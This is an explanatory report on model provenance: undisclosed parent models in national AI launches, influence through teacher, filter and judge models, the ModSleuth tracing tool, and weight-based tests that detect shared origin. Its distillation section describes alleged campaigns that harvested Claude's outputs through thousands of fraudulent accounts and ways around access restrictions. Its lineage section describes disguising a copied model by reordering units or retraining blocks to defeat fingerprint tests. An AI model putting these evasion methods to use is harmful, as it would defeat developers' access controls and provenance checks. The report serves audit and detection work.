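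On March 17, 2026, the Japanese internet company Rakuten presented **Rakuten AI 3.0** as the largest high-performance AI model in Japan. The model was part of GENIAC, a programme of Japan's economy ministry and the public funding agency NEDO, and Rakuten's founder, Hiroshi Mikitani, promoted it personally. According to 虎嗅网, developers opened the model's configuration file within hours and found the model type listed as "deepseek_v3". They also found that Rakuten had removed DeepSeek's MIT licence file and licensed the model in its own name under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence. Rakuten then added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright. The 虎嗅网 commentary quotes no explanation from the company.

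The configuration entry alone would not prove descent. It specifies which design the loading software should expect, and a developer could train a new model with DeepSeek's published design. The added notice makes descent much more likely, because it acknowledges DeepSeek's rights in something that Rakuten had released. Without the notice's wording, however, it is unclear whether it covers the weights or only code.

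虎嗅网 compares what Rakuten did to putting one's own label on a gift and selling it. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Apache 2.0 also lets anyone use the model free of charge. The removal of the licence file is still the most revealing detail in any of these cases. The MIT licence allowed Rakuten to modify, rename and republish the model, and required little more than keeping this file. Keeping it would have had no drawback for Rakuten except that readers would have seen DeepSeek's name. Rakuten may have been careless, but a developer who forgets about licences usually leaves the old file in place. The national framing of the launch gives Rakuten an obvious motive, though nobody has confirmed it.

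**South Korea's sovereign AI programme.** South Korea holds a state-backed competition to develop national models, called the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project. 虎嗅网, citing foreign press reports, writes that at least three of the five finalist teams used Chinese open-weight models. The specific findings differ from team to team:

| Team | Reported finding | What it would show if correct |
|---|---|---|
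| Naver | Image and audio encoders resembling those of Alibaba's Qwen | Possibly inherited weights in part of the model |
| SK Telecom | Inference code closely matching DeepSeek's | Reused code for running the model |
| Upstage | Components copied from GLM, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu, with some copyright marks still in place | Reused components, apparently code |

An encoder converts pictures or sound into numbers that the language model can process. It has its own trained weights, so a team that copies one has inherited part of its system from another developer, even if it trained its language model from random weights. This makes the finding about Naver the most relevant of the three to weight lineage, and "resembling" understates it. The SK Telecom team's inference code, by contrast, only runs the finished model. The claim that three finalists "used Chinese models" therefore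 covers quite different things.

The commentary doesn't include the teams' replies or a decision by the organisers, so it can't establish whether any team broke the rules. But the dispute shows that "trained from scratch" needs a definition before it can be a condition for public funding. A competition could require random initial weights for only the language model or for every trained component, and it could also require original code. A team that met the loosest definition but not the strictest could call its model home-made in good faith, while a critic called it copied.

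**HUMAIN's M3.** HUMAIN is an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In early September 2026, a post on X celebrated its new Arabic-language model as "100% Saudi". Readers soon noticed that the model had 428 billion parameters, with 23 billion active at a time, the same numbers as M3, which the Chinese company MiniMax had released in June. The two models also had nearly the same name. The poster then clarified that HUMAIN's model was based on MiniMax's.

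Reports differ on who made the claim. 虎嗅网 attributes it to the company and names the poster as Sultan Alfaifi. *惊天大瓜！中东土豪发纯血大模型，背后底座竟是MiniMax？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, attributes it to a Saudi internet user. Neither describes Alfaifi as a HUMAIN employee.

By contrast, the company's formal announcement credited MiniMax in the headline, calling humain-m3 "a Frontier Arabic Language Model Developed by MiniMax" (HUMAIN, 2026). The press release came out on September 3, a day after the date 虎嗅网 gives for the post. According to its text, which GDN Online carried, HUMAIN commissioned the model and MiniMax delivered it, training from the MiniMax-M3 line on more than one trillion further tokens of Arabic. The text also says that HUMAIN plans to release the weights under MiniMax's community licence once safety training is complete.

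HUMAIN's announcement gives the parent, the operation, who carried it out and the licence, which is more than most model cards on the hub offer. HUMAIN had evidently hired MiniMax well before the post, and any plan to release the weights under MiniMax's licence would have disclosed the connection anyway. The safer reading is therefore that a supporter or employee made a false boast and the company did not stand behind it. The timing doesn't rule out that HUMAIN was so clear only because readers had already found out, since a company can rewrite a headline overnight.

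HUMAIN had previously taken pride in ALLaM 34B, a model without a parent. When it released the model in August 2025, it said more than 120 specialists had trained it from scratch inside Saudi Arabia. A year later it built its most capable Arabic model on China's MiniMax-M3 and named the parent in the announcement's headline. Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026) reports that MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 11.3% the morning after the announcement, before closing up 1.8%.

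Other national projects have been open about a foreign parent. Singapore's national AI programme switched the base for its SEA-LION models from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, trained the new base on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, and called the result Qwen-SEA-LION-v4. Malaysia used DeepSeek for a project that its communications ministry launched in May 2025 as "sovereign AI" infrastructure. Officials in both countries evidently thought that a model could serve national purposes if the country controlled where it ran and what it learned. A foreign parent is embarrassing mainly when the developer has promised a domestic model, so the political motive for leaving the parent out is hard to separate from the prestige of training from scratch.

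### Which omissions come to light

Prestige and national pride fit Rakuten's case well, and would fit Huawei's if the accusation were true. Trade secrecy fits Cursor's only loosely. Nobody can estimate from these cases how often developers conceal a parent, because each became known through an outsider's discovery or accusation. There is no count of launches where a concealed parent went unnoticed, or of launches where outsiders looked for one and found nothing.

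The sample is even less representative because of how outsiders found the evidence. Cursor left a revealing ID in its servers' responses, and Rakuten left an entry in a configuration file. Upstage, according to 虎嗅网, failed to delete copyright marks. Such traces are easy to remove, and a more careful developer would have left outsiders with only the weights to examine, or only the outputs in a service like Composer 2. The known cases therefore probably over-represent careless developers, including some who never meant to hide anything.

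Even a model's outputs can occasionally reveal its parent. In June 2024, outsiders showed that the makers of the model Llama3-V had largely copied one of the Chinese MiniCPM models. In the test Zhang and Goldstein describe, the questions were rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, and the answers were the corresponding modern characters. The test worked because the questions were so unusual that an unrelated model would have been unlikely to answer correctly. Most parents have no such known peculiarity, and Bin Adil and Aamir point out that investigations of this kind depended on someone with the right skills happening to have free time.

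The examples are also skewed towards prominent launches, because thousands of people examine a model that a government or a famous company announces and almost nobody examines an upload with a dozen downloads. Prestige and politics are therefore bound to look important. The parents in all the launches from 2025 and 2026 are Chinese, or allegedly so, partly because Chinese open-weight models have become popular starting points and partly because 虎嗅网 assembled most of these examples to illustrate the worldwide spread of Chinese models. The examples don't show that developers are more likely to hide a Chinese parent than an American one.

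The hub samples can't supply the missing rate either, because Chen and colleagues would have counted a model as a root if its developer had started from another model and removed every public mention of the parent.

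## Influence through training data, teachers and judges

A developer who starts from random weights can truthfully leave the parent field blank, even if other companies' models heavily influenced the finished model. Those models may have written the training examples, chosen which web pages to keep, or scored the new model's answers. The hub has no field for this kind of help. The closest is the list of training datasets, which most uploaders leave out.

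### Teachers, filters and judges

In the family of six, Fern learned from text that Briar generated. The start-up would have given Briar many medical questions, stored its answers, and trained Fern to predict them token by token. It could also have used Briar to rewrite existing text. Nvidia used Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B to rephrase and translate web pages for the published dataset Nemotron-CC-v2.1, according to Adhikesaven and colleagues.

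Filtering removes pages without changing the wording of the rest. Briar would score each page in a collection, and the start-up would discard the pages below some cutoff. Briar's scores would then determine which pages Fern trained on, even though Briar wrote none of them.

A model can also label preferences. Fern writes two answers to a question, Briar picks the better one, and training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Each label carries at most one bit of information, but a developer can collect hundreds of thousands of them.

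In reinforcement learning, the judge scores answers while the new model is still training. Suppose Fern writes four answers and Briar scores them 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5. A common method adjusts Fern's weights in proportion to each answer's distance from the average:

+0.4, 0, −0.1, −0.3

The first answer becomes more likely and the last two less likely. If Briar favors long answers, Fern's answers will get longer, whether or not anyone wanted that.

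The American research institute Ai2 used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as a judge for its fully open Olmo 3 models, to score answers to questions that have no single checkable solution. It also used Qwen3-32B to generate some of Olmo 3's preference data. Nvidia built the judge for Nemotron 3 Super on a larger Qwen model.

### How ModSleuth traces these links

Adhikesaven and colleagues first spent many hours tracing such links by hand for a single model, without getting close to a complete list. They then built ModSleuth, which runs on Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code.

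For each release, ModSleuth collects the developers' own technical reports, model and dataset cards, code and blog posts, and excludes third-party sources. It lists every model and dataset that these documents mention and works out which mentions refer to the same thing. Names can be ambiguous. For example, "Olmo 3 32B" in a paper could mean Olmo-3-1125-32B or Olmo-3-32B-Think. ModSleuth therefore keeps a hierarchy of names for each family, from vague to exact, and attaches each claim at the most specific level that the evidence supports.

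ModSleuth then reads the documents again and proposes links. Each link must describe what the upstream model or dataset contributed and include a supporting passage from a source, and ModSleuth rejects any link without one. When two documents disagree, it flags the conflict for a separate audit, and people decide any cases the audit doesn't resolve. Finally, it repeats the search for each newly discovered model or dataset, because a release's own documents seldom describe how its upstream models were made.

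The researchers compared ModSleuth on four releases with four general-purpose AI systems, each of which received the task in a single prompt. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the proposed links against the cited evidence, and only the links it confirmed counted.

| Release | Developer | Links found by ModSleuth | Links found by the best rival for that release |
|---|---|---|---|
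| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 613 | 156 |
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | 305 | 91 |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 98 | 77 |
| DR Tulu | Ai2 | 44 | 46 |

ModSleuth found 1,060 links in all, while the next best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, found 314. Nearly all of ModSleuth's lead comes from Nemotron 3 Super and Olmo 3, which have long data pipelines with many intermediate datasets. For DR Tulu, a smaller project that trains a research assistant, one well-written prompt worked just as well.

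### What the links consist of

A wider count of 1,654 links also includes those that ModSleuth found while investigating something else, if they lie upstream of one of the four releases. In 813 of the links, a developer trained a model on a dataset. In another 350, something upstream, nearly always a model, generated, rewrote, filtered or otherwise processed training data. Only 28 are weight lineage, the kind of link that the base_model field records. The remaining 463 are indirect, such as links to models that developers used for evaluation.

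The ratio of 350 to 28 doesn't measure how much each kind of link matters. One fine-tuning link can pass on billions of weights, while one data link may involve only a small part of the training mix. For example, a set of maths problems called DAPO-Math makes up 1.36% of one of Nvidia's reinforcement-learning mixes and 0.10% of another. Three of the four releases also include models trained from random weights, so weight links were bound to be scarce. They would form a larger share among ordinary models on the hub, many of which are light modifications of a parent model.

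Between 75% and 82% of each release's links lead outside the developer's organisation, most often to OpenAI or Alibaba's Qwen team. The same few models recur as generators, filters and judges across the whole graph: Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 70 times, DeepSeek-R1 43 times, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 36 times and GPT-4.1 32 times. A quirk in one of them could therefore appear in releases from companies that have little else in common.

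The main text of DR Tulu's paper attributes the model's training data to OpenAI models, but an appendix mentions data from ScholarQA, a literature-search tool by Ai2. ScholarQA's code calls Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, so Claude was probably involved in producing that data, though someone could have changed the setting.

Anyone who relied only on model cards would miss most of this. ModSleuth's full graph has 9,112 links, including many that are not upstream of the four releases. The only evidence is in training code for 23.5% of the links, in technical reports for 30.5%, and in Hugging Face cards for 7.3%.

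The graph also shows developers training on material related to the tests whose scores they report. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super on data derived from SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and then made its score on that test a headline result. For another model, Nemotron-Cascade, Nvidia removed training examples from the software projects in the same test, a difference that buyers would need to know about when comparing the two scores.

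The counts have errors in both directions. ModSleuth finds only links that developers have declared, so the true number is higher, but no complete graph exists to show by how much. Qwen3 may appear to have few upstream models only because Alibaba published little about its training. The four releases are also unusually well documented, so ModSleuth would find far fewer links for a typical model. Some of the confirmed links may be wrong, because Claude models both found and checked them (Claude Opus 4.7 checked the wider count), and a checker from the same family may repeat the finder's mistakes.

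### From Llama's ratings to SmolLM3

SmolLM3's model card lists FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, among the training data. According to FineMath's card, a classifier (a small model that sorts or scores text) selected the pages. The classifier's developers trained it on ratings from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, according to its own card, but SmolLM3's card does not mention Llama.

```
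Llama-3-70B-Instruct
      │  rates pages for educational value
      ▼
finemath-classifier
      │  learns to imitate the ratings, then selects web pages
      ▼
FineMath
      │  becomes part of the pretraining data
      ▼
SmolLM3
```

Developers commonly have the large model rate only a sample of pages, and the classifier, which needs much less compute, rates the rest. Running a model with 70 billion parameters over an enormous collection of pages would take a lot of compute. Llama therefore affected which pages SmolLM3 trained on, but not how those pages were worded. If Llama gave high ratings to worked solutions and low ones to terse proofs, SmolLM3 would have trained on more worked solutions.

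The Llama 3 licence prohibits using the model, or "any output or results" from it, to "improve any other large language model", except Llama 3 itself and models derived from it. The ratings are plainly output. It is much less clear whether a classifier trained on the ratings, or the human-written pages it picked, also count as output. Adhikesaven and colleagues call this "an open interpretive question".

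Both answers have awkward consequences. If the clause covers models trained on data selected using the ratings, it applies to everyone who trains a language model on FineMath, including people who never agreed to Meta's terms. If it covers only the classifier, any developer can avoid it by training a small model on Llama's ratings and using that model to select the training data. Hugging Face made the classifier, FineMath and SmolLM3, so here the same organisation was involved at every step after Llama.

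Ai2 was more cautious with Olmo 3. It rebuilt a maths dataset with Qwen3 in place of Llama, and when it used a dataset from Nvidia, it kept only reasoning samples made without Llama models.

### Allegations of undeclared distillation

Developers often disclose this kind of influence freely when the teacher is an open-weight model. The American company Thinking Machines disclosed that it had used Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models to generate data for the first round of fine-tuning of its model Inkling, as 吴 reports. But owners of closed models sell access under terms that often forbid customers to train other models on the outputs. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes how a copier who sees only the teacher's outputs covertly obtains as many as possible and trains a student on them. Cisco's rules do not count distillation in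 this looser sense as provenance.

OpenAI has complained of such copying since early 2025. In February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to the online law and policy journal Just Security. Anthropic has made the most detailed allegations. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query its Claude models. By September, when it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic had accused seven.

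| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
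| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count given |

*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic had already accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses. The later count covers a period that ended after the June accusation, which may explain part of the increase.

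The alleged uses match those that other developers declare. Anthropic says Zhipu used Claude to judge other models' outputs, filter training data, and write tasks with their solutions. In February it had said that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Much of the traffic was meant to capture Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a student model.

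Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if they came from Kimi or a DeepSeek model. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If the allegations are true, a developer who collected training data through Moonshot's service could have recorded Kimi as the teacher when the text came from Claude. A developer who ran Kimi's published weights would not have had this problem.

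On September 8, the National Security Agency and other US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. On September 30, OpenAI linked the core of a campaign against its reasoning models to Moonshot. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI "did not offer hard evidence" for the link.

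### The published evidence and the response

Anthropic based its February accusations on IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure patterns, and in some cases on reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

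These claims are specific enough to check, but only with access to Anthropic's records, because neither publication includes the logs or account lists. Anthropic's interest in the matter also goes beyond lost business, since it supports American restrictions on chip exports to China. It argued in its February post that distillation makes those restrictions look less effective than they are.

Even complete logs would be better evidence of access than of training, because they would record who asked Claude what but not which answers ended up in a student model's training data. Some of the alleged traffic served other purposes, since Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal software. The logs may reveal more in a few cases. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and monitor its training runs, so a record of those sessions could show the training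 itself. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much any model gained from them, and EconoTimes makes a similar point about the Chinese AI sector as a whole.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times published one public response to the June accusation, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment by publication, and the defence came from Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used technique and described the accusation as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian is a former dean of the AI industry research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate, but its complaint concerns fake accounts and breaches of its terms, which Tian's point about the technique does not address.

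### Why comparing weights cannot settle the matter

Comparing weights can show that one model began as a copy of another, but training a model on Claude's text does not copy Claude's weights. Outsiders can't make the comparison anyway, because Claude's weights are secret. If Anthropic made it privately and found no match, the accused company could still have trained its model on Claude's text.

Nvidia's Nemotron family illustrates the difference between weights and behaviour. Some of its models started from Qwen's weights, some from Llama's and some from Nvidia's own. Nvidia has disclosed that it also used Qwen models to generate training data. Chang and colleagues compared the Nemotron models with a large catalogue of others and calculated what share of each one's nearest neighbours were Qwen models. They did this once with weights and once with behaviour, using a different catalogue each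 time.

| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Share expected by chance | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The models that Nvidia trained from scratch are somewhat closer to Qwen in behaviour than chance would predict, but not in weights. This pattern would be expected if Qwen's text had influenced them, but the evidence is weak because the group has only nine models in one catalogue and ten in the other. Chang and colleagues warn that similar behaviour can also come from shared data, tokenizers or training goals, and they do not attribute it to particular teachers.

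Behavioural tests are also harder to interpret when the suspected teacher is a popular chatbot, because its answers are all over the web and a student may pick up its habits from ordinary web pages. A company can also buy the text. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime trained partly on conversations with Claude bought from data vendors, who got them from services that had logged their users' sessions. A student's outputs could at best show that Claude's text was in its training data, not whether the developer had opened fake accounts, bought transcripts or collected web pages. The developer's own training records could show how it got the text, but only if someone had the power to demand them.

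Undeclared influence also affects developers who had no part in it. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If that is true, a developer who fine-tunes Qwen 3.7, or uses it to write or judge training data, is building a model that Claude has indirectly influenced. The developer's documentation would not show that influence, even if it covered every step the developer took.

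## Testing from the weights whether two models share an origin

Weight lineage is easier to detect than training influence, because a model that began as a copy of another keeps traces of the original in its weights. Even if the person who uploaded Elm left the parent field blank, an investigator could download Elm and Aspen, compare their weights and find that they are related.

### Why a common start leaves a trace

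Every layer of a typical language model has a feed-forward block with thousands of hidden units. Each unit multiplies the numbers entering the block by its own weights and adds the results. These weights occupy one row of a table, so unit 17 is the one whose weights are in row 17.

The order of the rows doesn't affect the model's answers. If a programmer swapped rows 17 and 4,000 and made the matching swap wherever else the block uses those units, the model would behave exactly as before. Training doesn't tie a particular function to a particular row. If a unit in Aspen comes to respond to French verbs, its position depends on the random numbers Aspen started with. Another model trained on the same data from different random numbers might have a similar unit in a different row, or no such unit at all.

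Fine-tuning keeps the rows in the same order. It starts from trained weights and usually changes them only a little, so row 17 of Briar still resembles row 17 of Aspen. Cedar's rows also resemble Aspen's, so Briar and Cedar resemble each other row by row.

### The independence test step by step

Zhu and colleagues designed a test for this shared order. Its starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, as they will be if the developers drew the starting weights separately. The test produces a p-value, the probability that independent models would show agreement at least as strong as that observed.

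Testing whether two models share an origin requires knowing how much agreement between their weights to expect by chance. Training hundreds of unrelated models to find out would be very expensive, so Zhu and colleagues shuffle an existing one. The order of a model's units is arbitrary, so its developers could just as easily have produced a copy with the units in a new random order. In one version of the test, the researchers made 99 shuffled copies of the first model and measured how far each copy's weights were from the second model's. If the two models are independent, the original has only a 1 in 100 chance of being closer than every copy. If the second model is a fine-tuned version of the first, the original should be much closer than any copy, because only its units are in the same order as the second model's.

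Earlier researchers had rejected the distance between weights as evidence because some related models are further apart than some unrelated ones. The shuffled copies give each pair of models its own baseline, which seems to remove the problem. But with 99 copies, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, and each extra copy takes more computation.

A faster version needs no copies:

1. Take the same table from the same layer of both models, with one row per unit.
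2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every row of one table and every row of the other. It is 1 if two rows have the same proportions and close to 0 if they have nothing in common.
3. Pair off the units, one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, with unit 1 paired with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.

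For unrelated models, the pairing is just a random order. The measure in the last step is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when every unit has its counterpart at the same position and averages 0 for random orders:

r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units, and d is the number of places between a unit's position and its partner's.

Suppose a block has five units, and the procedure pairs 1 with 1, 2 with 2, 3 with 4, 4 with 3, and 5 with 5. Two units are one place off, so the squared differences add up to 2:

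r = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

A standard formula converts this to a t-value, for which the probabilities are known:

t = r × √((h − 2) / (1 − r²)) = 0.9 × √(3 / 0.19) ≈ 3.6

With three degrees of freedom (h − 2), the formula gives a p-value of about 0.02, but it is only approximate for so few units. Five units have 120 possible orders, and five of those agree at least this well (the perfect order and the four that swap one pair of neighbours), so the exact probability is 5/120, or about 0.04. At either probability, unrelated models would match this well fairly often.

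Real blocks have thousands of units, so a close match is practically impossible by chance. For h units, r typically differs from 0 by about 1/√(h − 1) by chance, which is 0.5 for five units but only 0.01 for 10,000. With 10,000 units, an r of 0.9 gives a t-value of about 206. Even an r of 0.1, where the pairing only loosely follows the original order, gives a t-value of 10 and a p-value below 10⁻²².

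The last step combines the layers' p-values by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. Two layers with p-values of 0.02 each give a combined p-value of about 0.004. The models in the main experiment have 32 layers.

### What the test found

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models that share the design of Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama models and have publicly documented ancestry. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the test found all 69. The p-values reported for Llama 2 and four of its descendants were at or below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest positive number that ordinary software can represent. One of the four, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. By contrast, the p-value for Llama 2 and the independently trained Open LLaMA was 0.36.

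Comparing models' outputs is a less reliable test of shared origin than comparing their weights. CodeLlama, which Meta fine-tuned from Llama 2, differs more from Llama 2 in its output probabilities than two independently trained models do.

For unrelated models, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An auditor who treated any p-value below 0.05 as a match should therefore expect about seven false matches among the 141 unrelated pairs. The related pairs have p-values so low that the auditor can set the cutoff at one in a billion and still miss none of them.

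For a more demanding check, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same Olmo design and the same data, but with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. After 18 billion tokens, the p-value from the weights was 0.82. Similar training alone evidently doesn't produce a match on this test, whereas it was a possible explanation for the high correlation in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu. However, the two models were at an early stage of training, and developers train finished models on trillions of tokens.

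Zhu and colleagues also tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, against Meta's Llama 2-70B. The p-value was again the lowest possible, so the two models have a common origin. As controls, the researchers compared Llama 2-70B with two other models of the same design, Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, and got p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

These p-values are exact only if both models have the same architecture. At least one model must also have started from weights whose distribution doesn't depend on the order of the units, and its training must have treated all units alike, whatever their position. The usual training methods do this, but a procedure that gave later units a higher learning rate would not. Because only one model has to meet the requirements on starting weights and training, Aspen's developers can rely on a low p-value without trusting anything a suspect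 model's uploader says about its training.

A high p-value is less informative, because the models may be independent or someone may have rearranged the weights after copying them. A low p-value does not show which model came first, or whether both came from a third model.

### Altered and disguised models

The ordinary test compares units by position, so it can't handle pruned models, or models whose units someone has reordered to hide their origin.

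Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a more robust test that doesn't rely on the original order of the hidden units. In most current models, each hidden unit has incoming weights in two tables, called "gate" and "up". Anyone who reorders the units has to reorder both tables in the same way, or the model stops working. The test pairs up the two models' units twice, once by the numbers they produce with the gate table and once by those they produce with the up table, and then measures whether the two pairings agree. They should agree if the models are related, even if the units have been reordered, whereas for unrelated models the pairings are random and independent of each other.

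Nobody has proved that the robust test's output is a true p-value, because nobody can list every possible way of rewriting a model without changing its behaviour. The case for treating it as one rests on experiments, in which the results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and those for all the related pairs were at the minimum. The test also requires running both models on sample text, which takes more computing power than reading their files.

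To simulate someone hiding a model's origin, the researchers took Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and retrained a different feed-forward block from scratch in each of 32 trials. The test still detected the relationship every time. The researchers call this adversary "somewhat strong", which seems fair, since a well-funded company could retrain much more than one block.

The robust test can also be applied block by block. It showed which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta kept for the smaller Llama 3.2-3B and indicated which hidden units survived. Each block of the smaller model has 8,192 units, which match units spread across all 14,336 in the original. In a similar comparison of individual tables, Zhu and colleagues found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which has an unusual hybrid design, shares its token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model) and some attention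 tables with Mistral-7B. Such partial matches would help in disputes like the one over Naver's image and audio encoders.

### Fingerprinting tools from 2026

Newer methods mostly combine several measurements into a similarity score, or fingerprint comparison, instead of computing exact p-values. They are easier to use on a hub whose models have different designs, but their error rates have to be measured on models whose origins are already known.

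Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use singular values, which measure how strongly a table of weights stretches its input in different directions. For their main score, they condense each table's singular values into one number, plot these numbers across the layers, and correlate the curves of two models. The number equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Since weights usually average close to zero, it is almost proportional to the spread that Yoon and colleagues measured for Pangu. Any improvement over Yoon and colleagues' method therefore probably comes from adding the feed-forward tables and from how the curves are aligned when models differ in depth.

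Chen, Shang and Liu divided more than 110 pairs of models into those of independent origin, those of different sizes from one series, and those fine-tuned from a common base. Their score separated the common-base pairs perfectly from the same-series pairs. It also distinguished same-series pairs from independent ones better than older methods did. This is not always an advantage, because models in the same series, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, can have no weight lineage in common, and rating them as unrelated is then correct. To make finer distinctions among models with a common base, such as how much data each was fine-tuned on, they compare the directions associated with the singular values.

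Bin Adil and Aamir built their tool modelDNA for speed. It fetches selected parts of a model's files, typically 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, and takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection. It combines the spread of weights across layers, the small tables that rescale numbers between operations, a direct comparison of about half a million sampled weights per type of table, and singular values. A score of 0.90 or more counts as a match, and a score between 0.50 and 0.90 is inconclusive.

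The tool works well with common forms of quantization. In the direct comparison of weights, a four-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Elm should therefore be easy to recognise as a relative of Aspen.

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit first compares the models' configurations and, if those are inconclusive, compares five features of the weights. Two concern the token embeddings, and the others are the rescaling tables, the distribution of weight sizes across layers, and the weights themselves. Cisco writes that identical architecture specifications are enough to class two models as related, which contradicts its own rules on provenance. The kit must use a stricter test in practice, because it correctly classed Open LLaMA and Llama 2 as unrelated.

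| Method | What it compares | Pairs tested | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence test (Zhu and colleagues) | Order of hidden units | 210, of which 69 related | None |
| Spectral fingerprints (Chen, Shang and Liu) | Singular values and their directions | More than 110 | None between common-base and same-series pairs |
| modelDNA (Bin Adil and Aamir) | Four types of weight measurement | 120, of which 13 related | None |
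| Model Provenance Kit (Cisco) | Configuration and five weight features | 111, of which 55 related | 4 |

These figures can't be used to rank the tools, because each team chose its own test cases. Cisco's four errors all involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers of half the width, or rebuilding a model's vocabulary. All four were apparently missed relationships, which would be about 7% of the related pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir left two difficult models out of their count. modelDNA found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had enlarged a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and it returned no verdict on a copy in a quantization format that it can't fully read.

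Small trials also can't establish that false accusations are rare. With no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs, the true rate could still be nearly 3% per pair, and modelDNA has 37 base models to compare with each suspect. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.66, which is in the range where the tool gives no verdict, although Bin Adil and Aamir describe this range as empty in their results. They fitted the scores to artificial examples and advise against reading a score of 0.94 as a 94% probability.

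### Recovering the recipe of a merge

A merged model such as Dogwood should match more than one parent, and the proportions can sometimes be worked out too. In the earlier example, one weight was 0.54 in Briar, 0.48 in Cedar and 0.51 in Dogwood. If Dogwood is a mixture of the other two, with a share α from Briar, then:

0.51 = α × 0.54 + (1 − α) × 0.48

The solution is α = 0.5. Some α will fit almost any three numbers, but if the same α fits half a million weights, chance is not a plausible explanation. modelDNA finds the shares, which must add up to one, that best fit all its sampled weights.

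This condition is essential because the parents of a merge are usually fine-tuned from the same base, which makes them almost identical, and the calculation can't tell their contributions apart. Knowing the base lets the tool subtract it and work with the changes that fine-tuning made. Changes from separate rounds of fine-tuning usually have little in common, so their shares are much easier to separate. At the example position, Aspen had 0.50, so Briar's change was +0.04, Cedar's was −0.02, and Dogwood's was +0.01, which is half of Briar's change plus half of Cedar's.

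Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method on merges with published recipes. The developer of NeuralPipe-7B-slerp had varied the proportions from layer to layer, and modelDNA recovered the pattern for the attention tables with a correlation of 0.999. For Monarch-7B, which has three parents, the recipe and the estimates were:

| | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Parent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published share | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
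| Estimated share | 0.371 | 0.347 | 0.291 |

Despite these accurate estimates, the tool classified Monarch-7B as ambiguous. It reports a merge only if the mixture's error is at least 30% smaller than the best single parent's, and for Monarch the reduction was 22%. An unmerged model fine-tuned from the same base as the candidates can reach about 25%, because an extra candidate always improves the fit a little. A threshold low enough to detect Monarch would therefore also mislabel ordinary fine-tuned models as merges.

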